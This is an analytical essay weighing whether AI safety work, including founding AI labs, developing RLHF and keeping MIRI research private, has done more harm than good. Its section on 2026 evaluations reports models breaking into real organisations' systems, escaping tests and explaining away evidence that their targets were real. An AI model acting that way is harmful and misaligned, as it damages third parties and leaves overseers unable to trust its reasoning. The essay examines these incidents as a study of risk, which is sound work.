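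The way out favoured in "The Paralysis Argument" is to aim at improving the very long-term future. The argument weighs a small, foreseeable benefit against vast indirect effects, and this contrast disappears when the intended benefit is also long-term. The paper's examples are work against engineered pandemics and climate change, and safety research meant to prevent human extinction would qualify for the same reason. The argument therefore still allows the people in AI safety who are most worried about doing harm to act, though it allows few others to.

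When harm is given extra weight, a project has to do more good than harm after that weight is applied. If harm counts double and the good and bad outcomes are equally large, the project needs at least a two-in-three chance of turning out well, and few people in AI safety could honestly claim that for their projects.

### What near-even odds are worth

If harm gets no extra weight, a project can be worth doing at much lower odds of success. Suppose an ambitious project has a 55 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 45 percent chance of doing 80 units of harm. Its expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 55 − 36 = +19. A modest project with a 95 percent chance of doing 5 units of good and a 5 percent chance of doing 2 units of harm has an expected value of 4.75 − 0.10, or about +4.7. The ambitious project's expected value is about four times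 as high, even though it would do serious harm almost half the time.

A funder who insists on "robustly positive" work, meaning work that is very unlikely to do harm, will choose the modest project. Over twenty such choices, the funder gives up an expected 287 units. Twenty independent ambitious projects would together have about a 13 percent chance of doing net harm and about a 75 percent chance of doing more good than twenty modest ones.

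But the ranking is fragile:

| | Ambitious project | Modest project |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates taken at face value | +19 | +4.7 |
| Harm counts double | −17 | +4.6 |
| Chance of success ten points lower | +1 | +4.0 |

Harm has to count only about 1.4 times as much as benefit for the modest project to be the better choice. People who accept the doctrine of doing and allowing have no reason to correct this extra weight on harm, because for them it is a moral judgment.

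An error in the estimate matters just as much. If the ambitious project's real chance of success is below 47 percent, eight points lower than its founders estimated, the modest project is the better choice. Founders who have spent a year on an idea can easily be that overoptimistic. When nobody independent has checked the numbers, demanding robustly positive work is a crude but reasonable defence against this. But if the estimates are sound, that demand gives up a lot of expected benefit, so paying someone to check them will often be better.

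The demand also makes sense when a failure would end the series of projects. Gains and losses average out over twenty projects only if a bad result in the third still allows the other seventeen to go ahead. A project that might turn a government against the whole field, or contribute to an irreversible catastrophe, doesn't meet this condition. In principle, the funder should then replace the −80 with a much larger loss and repeat the calculation. But people seldom know how large that loss would be, so refusing such projects outright may be safer than guessing.

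### How often the work backfires

Some experienced people, including Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, think the real odds are closer to even than 55 to 45. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 podcast episode from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin asked whether someone with a well-defined AI safety project could be 60 percent confident of doing good, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought they were worse than 51 to 49. In his view, people will always overestimate how reliably good their own actions are, and the odds will look closer to even as they take more considerations into account.

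He easily thought of ways good work could go wrong. A method for detecting deception in AI might draw people away from another method that would have worked. It might persuade a company that its system is safe when it isn't, or help a small group seize power with an AI that reliably obeys them. A good researcher might also annoy someone whose opinion matters.

The estimate is less discouraging in context. Karnofsky was judging actions by their effect on the whole future, over billions of years, and he thought malaria nets were also very close to 50/50 by that standard. When Wiblin suggested 60 to 40 for work on alignment or security, judged over a few decades, Karnofsky broadly agreed that the smaller scope made such odds more reasonable. He said people who want a small but robustly positive impact should perhaps work on global poverty or farm animal welfare, though he himself was excited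 to work on AI safety.

He also expected the odds to improve if the whole field grew. If 101 independent projects each have a 51 percent chance of doing one unit of good and a 49 percent chance of doing one unit of harm, the total is positive about 58 percent of the time. With 1,001 projects this rises to 74 percent, and with 10,001 to 98 percent. Projects that rest on the same mistaken theory would fail together, so the real improvement would be smaller. A large programme can still be justified when each researcher should be humble about whether their own project will help.

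The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer thread, that for anyone making a serious effort to do good, the chance that the work doesn't matter is typically much more important than the chance that it does harm. He was responding to someone who asked him to imagine that, a century from now, his research had clearly turned out to be net bad, and to explain what had happened. His possible explanations included that he had crowded out better researchers, convinced people of false conclusions, or provided cover for irresponsible projects.

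Christiano granted that perhaps half of all well-intentioned actions make the world worse through unpredictable knock-on effects. But he thought the predictable harms people imagine rarely add up to much, because it is hard to change the world a great deal by accident. He also agreed with the critics that one more person adds little to capabilities work but a good deal to alignment. He made exceptions for attempts to gain political power or undermine other people's plans, and was sympathetic to extreme caution in biosecurity.

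Another participant answered that people who are right about AI risk may understand things about AI that most of the field has missed, so they could contribute far more to AI progress than most groups of their size. This weakens the argument from numbers, though mainly for researchers with unusually good ideas.

Karnofsky and Christiano disagree less than the two remarks suggest, since both think the distant effects of almost anything are about as likely to be good as bad. In practice, they differ over how often work that has an effect turns out well. A project with a 90 percent chance of having no effect, a 9 percent chance of +100 and a 1 percent chance of −100 has an expected value of +8. Removing all risk of harm raises this to +9, while doubling the chance of having any effect, good or bad, raises it to +16. If the chances of good and bad effects are instead 6 percent and 4 percent,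 the expected value is +2. Removing the risk of harm then raises it to +6, while doubling the chance of an effect raises it only to +4. In this simple model, Christiano's priority is correct if more than two thirds of the projects that have any effect do good. Below that, preventing harm adds more value.

### Whether inaction is safer

Abandoning a project can have unforeseeable consequences too, but people who don't know whether the project will do good or harm often treat that as the safe choice. In the traffic example, which MacAskill and Mogensen take from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, staying at home also changes the traffic, and with it who will be born. The unforeseeable consequences of staying at home are as large as those of driving, and nobody has more reason to expect them to be good. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance cluelessness.

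The same is true of a safety project. If it has a 51 percent chance of making the future better, then dropping it has a 51 percent chance of making the future worse. A person who believes in the doctrine of doing and allowing can still prefer to drop it, because they would rather allow a harm than do one. Someone who cares only about the outcome can't justify dropping it this way. For them, the unknown effects count equally for and against the project, so the choice depends on the foreseeable ones. To justify holding back, they need to identify a particular harm that the project is likely to cause and have some idea of its size.

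## Safety work that sped up AI or did damage

Defenders of restraint can point to specific harms. People worried about AI risk helped start three of the leading AI companies. Safety researchers developed a training method used in ChatGPT. In 2026, tests meant to measure dangerous abilities led to break-ins at real organisations. How strongly these cases support restraint depends on what would have happened without the people involved and whether more caution would have changed what they did.

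### Founding the leading companies

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines and took their dangers seriously long before most AI researchers did. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Early investors included Peter Thiel, who was also funding the organization now called MIRI, and Jaan Tallinn, later a major donor to work on AI risk. As far as outsiders can tell, one hope was to gather the best researchers under careful leaders, who could slow development near the end and check everything. Google bought the company in 2014.

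OpenAI followed in 2015, partly because Elon Musk and Sam Altman did not want Google to control the technology. DeepMind now had a rival, so it became much less likely that one careful lab would be far enough ahead to take its time. In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to start Anthropic as a more safety-minded alternative. Investors in or close to effective altruism supplied most of the $580 million it raised in 2022.

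The best-documented decision in this history is Open Philanthropy's grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains the decision. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, along with a board seat for its executive director, Karnofsky, who would help oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It reasoned that if AI transformed society within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence the outcome far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk.

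That forecast has held up well. But in its published reasoning, the foundation never considered whether the money, or the endorsement that came with it, would speed AI up. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters. Advisers who work for the applicant are a poor check on enthusiasm for a grant, though the foundation also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations, and none of this proves the decision wrong.

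OpenAI would probably have carried on without the money. It had other large donors, and in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than thirty times the grant. The endorsement may have mattered more if it encouraged people worried about AI risk to work there, though nobody has measured this. In an interview published in January 2023, Karnofsky called it highly debatable whether OpenAI had been bad for the world, but agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare. Open Philanthropy's influence at OpenAI didn't last. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023, a board that included Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy, dismissed Altman. He was back within a week, and Toner lost her seat.

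If the foundation had been more cautious and refused the grant, little would have changed. Caution among OpenAI's founders would have mattered much more, but a norm of restraint within the AI safety community would have had little influence on Musk or Altman. It might have kept some of OpenAI's early staff from joining.

### Whether the world would be safer without them

Defenders of the companies point out that the companies now employ many safety researchers, pay them well and let them work on the strongest models. The companies also make warnings about AI harder to dismiss. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) called for the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of coordinating its pace as soon as possible, and noted that some of the company's senior leaders had signed a letter asking for more coordination. Officials can't easily attribute such a request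 to ignorance when it comes from a company that would have to slow down too.

Critics respond that there would be less to warn about if nobody had founded these companies. Each one became another competitor, and much of their safety work deals with problems in their own products. The same researchers might have done useful work elsewhere and had more time to do it.

How much OpenAI sped up AI depends largely on how fast Google would have moved without it. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a discussion of his own work at OpenAI, Christiano noted that mainstream language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Alec Radford of OpenAI then trained transformers to predict large amounts of text, and Christiano saw no connection between that work and alignment. So the main ideas didn't come from safety research, but one came from a company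 that safety-minded people had helped to build. Google had chosen not to scale up language models aggressively, so without OpenAI the current kind of AI might well have arrived a year or more later.

This makes the counter-reply strongest for OpenAI and weaker for Anthropic, which joined a race already under way. The counter-reply also assumes that safety researchers would have used an extra year well. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen once people have systems close to the dangerous kind to work with. If he is right, a year of delay in 2018 was worth much less than a year would be now. Founding OpenAI probably sped AI up far more than any safety paper did, but whether it did net harm is still unclear.

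### Feedback training and ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI in 2017. He considered testing it with artificial feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real human judgments would be more convincing. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who also wanted to use the method for alignment, started a larger team to apply it to language models. The team finished its first project in 2019. A follow-up paper brought the method close to commercial use, and some of the team began putting it into products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million monthly users two months later.

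That January, Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had never expected RLHF alone to make very powerful AI safe, but he wanted to reach harder methods in which AI systems help people judge work that they can't judge unaided. Those methods all depend on learning from expensive human feedback. Most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought this was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might later go wrong with it. He also thought that a working system would show which predicted dangers were real, and that a field that avoided anything useful would never learn to put its ideas into practice.

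As for harm, his "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI a few days closer (0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days).

One critic in the comments thought this estimate was far too low, crediting ChatGPT with about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. He was happy to accept it once he learned that the critic was counting total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made the increase 2 to 5 percent.

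They still disagreed about the effect on timelines. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up AI by 1 to 4 weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because much of the new money would go to companies aiming directly at human-level AI, and because the release might have set off a race between Google and Microsoft. By the critic's estimate, RLHF would account for at least 4 to 8 of those weeks.

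Christiano gave RLHF much less credit for ChatGPT's success. He thought it succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He also thought training it to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well. He cited comparisons between two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, which showed a modest difference. Those models may also have differed in their training data, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of RLHF.

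The critic's best evidence came a few weeks later, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that abused and threatened some of its users. The critic relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably trained it badly, because older models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did. A further comment suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones. This seems plausible, and it would mean that comparisons of average quality understate RLHF's commercial value, because a company's decision to release a chatbot depends heavily on its worst answers.

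The critic and Christiano disagreed about whether someone else would have done the same work. About two and a half years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and the critic knew of no company with its own RLHF programme except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. In September 2022 DeepMind described a chatbot trained with RLHF, but Irving had moved there by then, so it is hardly an independent case. Christiano answered that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good. The critic thought Schulman cared enough about safety that a forceful argument might have stopped him. If so, a norm of restraint could have caused some delay.

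A different commenter argued that the safety researchers who developed RLHF achieved nothing if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm otherwise. Christiano replied that most science mainly makes things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right that the commenter's argument leaves out the benefits. But developing RLHF sooner brings products forward as well as safety research, so his defence holds only if safety research gained more than products did.

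He conceded that the head start on RLHF was worth less than he had expected in 2017. Most of the work he had hoped to build on RLHF did not go well with GPT-3 and began to succeed only with later models. It needed models about 100 times larger than he had estimated. The team could have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF.

He also doubted that delay would have gained much time. He argued that if people underestimate AI for longer, investment comes later but rises more abruptly, which cancels most of the gain. One commenter replied that it would be better still if everyone then decided not to rush. That is true, but it would require an agreement that did not exist.

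Even by the critic's estimate, ChatGPT as a whole sped up AI by less than four months. Abstaining from RLHF would probably have delayed AI by weeks, and would have meant less practical experience with alignment. Christiano thought the stronger argument against people like him was that they had helped train language models at all.

### Mechanize

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil announced Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can practise ordinary jobs. Its stated aim is to automate all work. The founders came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI and had received much of its money from Open Philanthropy. Some people in the AI safety community felt that donors had paid for expertise to improve safety, and that the founders were now using it to advance AI capabilities.

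The company probably has little effect on timelines, because AI developers were already building such training environments and buying them from other suppliers. Anthropic said that by spring 2026 it was producing them faster than its systems could check them.

Appeals to caution would not have prevented Mechanize, because its founders think faster automation would be good for the world. The unilateralist's curse doesn't describe them well, since it concerns people who share a goal and misjudge how to reach it. The case is more of a problem for funders, who can't predict what the people they support will believe or do five years later.

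### Tests that reached outsiders

In the summer of 2026, safety work directly harmed outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company's models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The tests used fictional targets and should have run without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside contractor left a connection open. In the most serious case, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

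Anthropic found the breaches by searching 141,006 test runs. It began the search only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest breach had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggested the company would have caught it unprompted. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

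Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September it revised this account, saying that its models had tended to explain away considerable evidence that their targets were real, and that it regretted relying so heavily on what the models stated in their reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected a similar problem on 28 July. In 10 of 122 test runs, AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, 19 times in all. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and, according to the legal news service Out-Law, had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do there. AISI wrote in its technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) on his weblog, that the attempts failed and that it knew of no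 resulting harm, so this was a near miss.

AISI ended the tests and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Anthropic paused its external cybersecurity tests. In August it reported that it had added monitoring that can stop a test as it runs and had moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It also asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt practices including no internet access by default, checks before each test, explicit limits on what a model may target, and continuous monitoring. The external tests then resumed. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic also gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings without approval, subject to limited redactions.

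These breaches would not have happened without the tests, but a company that skips such tests has to release its models without knowing what they can do. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. The missing precautions were quite ordinary, such as checking a connection before starting. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security, and had reassigned about 150 product engineers to that and related work, but it still overlooked its evaluations. Perhaps people are less careful about the risks of work that they think of as safety work.

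### Whether safety measures make the eventual failure worse

*AI Safety*, a philosophy paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, argues that safety measures may increase the eventual damage even when they work. In its analogy, a rock climber who is certain to fall at some point asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would improve her grip and let her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse.

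Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A serious failure will happen eventually. The paper suggests counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

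It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve fast enough to prevent the failure. They argue that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and that destruction requires none of the precision that near-perfect safety does. Even if safety and danger grew at the same average rate, danger would sometimes be ahead.

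A simple model shows how much depends on the premises. Suppose a failure in the first year would do one unit of damage, and that damage doubles each year. Suppose also that the danger ends after five years, because people have either learned to make AI reliably safe or stopped building it. The table gives the expected damage for different annual chances of failure.

| Annual chance of failure | If the first failure ends AI development | If development continues after failures |
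|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.5 | 23.3 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 15.5 |
| 25% | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the first failure ends development, Cappelen and colleagues are partly right. Cutting the annual risk from 50 to 25 percent raises the expected damage, because failures come later and do more harm. Cutting it to 10 percent brings the expected damage below its original level. Without the five-year limit, failure would eventually be certain, and cutting the annual risk would never reduce the expected damage. So their conclusion depends on being sure that the dangerous period has no end. They say that complete confidence in an AI apocalypse, the most extreme outcome, would be unwise.

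When development continues after a failure, safety measures help at every level of risk. Cappelen and colleagues consider the related idea that people might learn from failures, and reply that if their argument holds for one climb, it holds for every climb. That is true only if the climber starts again from the ground each time, and an AI company that resumes work after an accident still has the models it had already built. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work for weeks, then continued from where they had stopped. Those incidents came nowhere near causing 10,000 deaths, and a real catastrophe might lead to a lasting halt. But to recommend less safety on these grounds, someone would have to expect a disaster that would stop AI permanently without doing so much harm that the halt wasn't worth it.

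The third premise also fits some kinds of safety work better than others. RLHF resembles the climber's chalk because it makes AI more useful and attracts investment. A test that leads a company to delay a release has the opposite effect. Cappelen and colleagues also allow for mixed cases, such as handles fixed to the rock. These would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so providing them might be a great idea. The researchers present the argument as a puzzle and suggest that anyone who accepts it might favour banning some AI research or redirecting safety work. In practice, the argument is most useful as a warning about weak safeguards that lead people to build stronger systems.

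### Harms that people allege

Many other possible harms have much less evidence behind them. Schmied collected the ones he takes seriously in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (June 2026). Bad regulation could make things worse or raise the risk of war between great powers, and activists could polarise people against the cause. As the field grows and becomes more professional, its members could become less honest. Trying to control AI systems could turn the systems against the people controlling them, or could be a form of mistreatment if the systems have interests that matter morally. Schmied also shares Karnofsky's worries about false reassurance and about a small group seizing power, and adds that such a seizure might be worse than AI taking over by itself.

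The list also includes capabilities externalities, the only item for which Schmied gives historical examples (RLHF and the founding of the three companies). Some of the other claims can't be tested yet, because nobody knows whether AI systems have morally important interests or how rule by a few people would compare with rule by AI. False reassurance is easier to study. The finding that some safety benchmarks mostly track capabilities shows how it could arise, but Schmied names no accident it caused.

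He left out several worries that he finds less plausible, including that stories about AI catastrophe teach models to behave badly and that the field will lose credibility through failed predictions of doom. He tentatively puts the probability that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far at about 60 percent. He also worries that overconfidence in the field makes people too ready to act.

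The list, published the month before Anthropic's disclosure, doesn't mention safety tests that break into other people's systems. A commenter raised a similar concern, that security software has often given attackers a new way in because it runs with high privileges, and that AI safety tools carry some of the same risk.

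## Research avoided and results kept private

Abandoned work leaves little record, but *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, the 2023 essay against individual withdrawal, tries to list the harms of restraint. It argues that because people can describe almost anything as shortening timelines, many who had set out to make AI safe had become afraid to work on it, and that delay was taking priority over safety when the two conflicted.

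### Three kinds of withdrawal

The most widely accepted form of avoidance is staying out of capabilities research. Zvi, for example, warned readers that people who go into AI to help usually end up working mostly on capabilities. The essay lists several drawbacks of staying out. If everyone who worries about the risk leaves, the people building the most powerful systems will be those who worry least. There would also be fewer jobs for alignment researchers, because the companies that hire them are those that take the risk seriously, and the field already had more qualified applicants than money to pay them. Researchers outside the companies have less computing power and less practical knowledge, and engineers who don't care about the problem won't read what they write.

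Some people also avoid alignment research that might help capabilities, or do it and tell hardly anyone. Secrecy keeps findings from the engineers who build the strongest systems and stops alignment researchers from talking freely to each other. Avoiding the research may also steer people towards unproductive work. Learning how to build a safe general intelligence involves learning a good deal about how to build a general intelligence, so a researcher who drops every idea relevant to capabilities will drop many of the promising ones.

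The broadest kind of caution covers anything connected with AI. Zvi advised against funding AI companies and had doubts about building applications on top of language models, because successful applications attract more investment. Soares praised DeepMind for creating less excitement about its work than it could have. The essay warns that start-ups, investors and online groups could be left with nobody who takes the risk seriously, and could use AI without thinking about it.

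One commenter jokingly carried the logic further, arguing that all economic activity has some connection to AI, so a worried person should quit their job and live off the land as a hermit. Since even the local ecosystem may touch the economy, learning to survive on sunlight should become a research priority. Withdrawal really does have no natural stopping point unless somebody estimates how much each step achieves.

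### How much delay it buys

The author never makes that estimate, and leaves readers to judge how much this abstaining slows AI and whether the delay is worth the sacrifice. When Byrnes pressed the point, the author answered that the sacrifice was too great on almost any view of how valuable a slowdown is. That can be true only if the slowdown is below some length, since a ten-year delay would justify far greater sacrifices than a one-day delay.

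In a separate discussion, a safety researcher roughly guessed that adding 10 percent more people to capabilities research would speed it up by only about 3 percent, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends heavily on computing power. If losing people has a similar effect, the departure of one capabilities researcher in ten would delay AI by about six weeks over four years. If that tenth were a thousand people, each would have delayed AI by about an hour by staying away for four years.

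An average like this hides large differences between people. Someone who founds a company or invents an important method may account for months, and most graduate students for much less than an hour. The figures therefore support the essay's defense of the student who wants a doctorate in machine learning, but they favor its opponents when the person withdrawing is one of the few who could change the pace of the industry.

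### Objections to the essay

Byrnes accepted that most of the listed costs are real but described them more modestly. In his account, if worried people don't join the leading companies, the companies will still exist, but a smaller share of their staff will care about the risk and they will presumably make a little less progress. He was also sceptical that alignment research needs the newest models.

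Byrnes and the author disagreed most about timelines. The author thought most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about timelines and asked only how to make AI safer. Byrnes replied that safety can't be separated from timelines, because more time allows more safety research and perhaps better laws. He said that someone who decides in advance to ignore timelines won't notice when a project shortens them a great deal for almost no benefit. He added that the author could argue that shorter timelines do no harm, but then most of the essay would be irrelevant.

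Other comments by the author suggest why they saw less to lose. They did not expect alignment to be very hard, and they thought OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were all doing more good than harm. People who expect alignment to be easy lose little by having less time to solve it. The author presented the essay's conclusion as holding across a wide range of beliefs, but it is much more convincing to readers who share this optimism.

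The essay also relied on a forecast that careful people would probably build the first human-level AI, and would do so with the utmost caution. Byrnes doubted this in 2023, because he could imagine companies being far more careful than they had been. The incidents of 2026 mostly support him. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares [So8res] and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes of AI agents inside OpenAI to May and the break-ins at other companies to July. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and his co-authors are campaigning against the companies, but the companies' own reports confirm the break-ins. The incidents don't show that a company with fewer worried employees would have done better.

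The objector argued that independence from the companies makes researchers more credible, and pointed out that neither Stuart Russell nor Yoshua Bengio, both professors, works for a leading AI company. The author replied that both owe their credibility to the AI research they published, and that worried students now feel they should avoid such research. The objector thought it would take decades for the loss of these students to matter.

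Evidence from MIRI, which wants AI development halted, partly supports the author. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that statements by Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern machine learning, seemed pivotal in making people take the risk of extinction more seriously in 2023, as did a statement signed by the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. So MIRI's campaign benefited from the reputations of people who had advanced the technology it wants to stop. Bengio's case also fits the objector's view, since he had a record in AI research and was independent of the companies.

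Another commenter argued that mistaken caution does less harm than mistakenly going ahead. Some theorists think that the best alignment work doesn't need large models. If they are wrong and people follow their advice, alignment research slows down, but capabilities research slows down more. If they are right and people ignore them, AI development speeds up for the sake of less useful alignment research. This reasoning works if everybody stops working with large models. If only worried people stop, capabilities research barely slows, while alignment research that needs large models could lose most of its staff.

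### Ideas that others will discover anyway

Byrnes thought the essay had missed one kind of case. A researcher may have an idea that, if true, is important and that other people would have to discover in order to build human-level AI. Byrnes keeps such ideas private, and he called this a clear win. He expects someone else to publish them eventually, and until then he may keep working out their consequences.

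Whether Byrnes should wait to publish an idea depends on the safety work that would follow from it. If others would need two years to rediscover the idea, publishing it now gives both capabilities researchers and other safety researchers a two-year head start. Waiting is clearly better if Byrnes can do the safety work alone, or if that work would be just as useful later. It is a poor choice if the work needs many people and a long time, because those people would start when dangerous AI is closer.

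He applies the rule as part of a broader habit of judging each case separately. A person who joins OpenAI to promote safety should keep asking what they are actually working on, whether they are promoting safety as they intended, and whether colleagues are changing their views in ways they wouldn't endorse. An investor should ask who would otherwise have provided the money. Byrnes found his own decisions about publishing stressful and expected never to learn whether he had made them well. Three years later, Byrnes (2026) opened his annual review, *My AGI safety research*, with a borrowed joke that treats "robustly positive" work on AI risk as a mythical animal.

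### Secrecy at MIRI

MIRI made this kind of caution a written policy. In November 2018, Nate Soares announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI would keep most of its discoveries private unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Most research groups publish unless they have a reason not to.

The policy mainly protected a programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. Its researchers wanted a new foundation for AI that people could understand from the bottom up, as an alternative to gradient descent, the long series of small adjustments by which developers train today's models. Soares gave several reasons for keeping the results private:

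- A successful theory of alignment might turn out, years later, to help capabilities as well.
- The fear of helping capabilities was already affecting how researchers thought. Many avoided having ideas whose dangers they had not yet examined.
- Outsiders would gain little from half-formed work. Soares compared it to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced their contents to a few equations.
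- Writing for a wide audience and defending unfinished intuitions takes time away from research.

MIRI had tested part of this by holding retreats and setting aside rooms where everyone knew that nothing would leave the group. Researchers reported that they thought more freely there. The new policy extended the arrangement to the whole organisation, so that people could share an idea with colleagues before asking whether it was safe to make public. MIRI was using secrecy partly to cure excessive caution. The essay's description of paralysed researchers fits the habit Soares wanted to break better than it fits his remedy, but the only evidence for the remedy was researchers' own reports.

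Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, judge their ability, raise money and get criticism from outside. It would also help other researchers less, though this did not worry him much because few of them were using its work. He still expected the policy to make MIRI's research considerably faster overall.

He also conceded that publishing was less dangerous if timelines were short. If the methods of 2018 were already close to producing human-level AI, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence capabilities. He was unwilling to rely on this because MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines. Later events look closer to the short-timeline case, in which secrecy mattered least, since developers reached the models of 2026 largely by scaling up methods that MIRI was trying to replace.

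The research did not move as fast as promised. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the programme had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because progress was too slow for their timelines. Soares couldn't say whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

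### "Overly cautious"

The 2023 essay quotes a judgment from someone who had worked at MIRI, that "we were overly cautious with infosec" (information security). The speaker was Thomas Kwa, and he was talking about a different project, which began almost two years after the announcement that the 2017 programme had failed. Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023), in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, discuss it in detail. (Bird Concept and Raemon are usernames.)

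Kwa joined a small team in September 2022. Soares advised the team for about one week in six, and the project came to centre on learning his way of thinking. But he withheld many of his specific ideas from the team because they were close to insights about capabilities. He reasoned that a good team could succeed without the ideas and this one would probably fail even with them, so the benefit of sharing them didn't justify the risk.

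The team needed Soares's approval to share anything he told them, but they could share their own ideas freely. They struggled to separate the two. One of Kwa's ideas might depend on a way of looking at the problem that he had learned from Soares, so he would have needed a long conversation about where each part came from before sharing it. The team therefore had little incentive to share anything.

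The theory behind these rules was that Soares and Yudkowsky think in a way that helps with both alignment and capabilities. If the team talked to other alignment researchers, this way of thinking might spread to OpenAI and speed up its work. Kwa concluded that the team had too little evidence for this and should have shared more. Because they were stuck, they probably had nothing very dangerous to reveal, and advice would have been especially valuable. When they did talk to Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher outside the project, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. Soares had predicted in 2018 that secrecy would prevent MIRI from getting this kind of criticism.

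A teammate, Jeremy Gillen, disagreed. He found the secrecy rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in those six months than in any other period of his life, although he too considered the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment. He thought poor communication with Soares had slowed the team by about half. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience and a lack of concrete problems to work on. He thought full access to Soares's ideas would probably have helped, but he wasn't sure. Soares said he had been reluctant to mentor the team at all and had agreed to a limited arrangement that nobody found ideal.

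Kwa suggested instead that a project stay open until it starts to produce impressive results, and then go private. This rule would have suited his team, which never reached that stage. It depends on his view that breakthroughs seldom arrive all at once. If he is wrong, a project could publish most of the steps towards a dangerous discovery before anyone thought of making it private.

### From private research to a public campaign

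In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication higher priorities than research. MIRI said it did this mainly because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and because the public and officials had responded to warnings about extinction better than it expected. It then set out to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025). Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026) describes the book as the point when Soares gave up on a technical solution.

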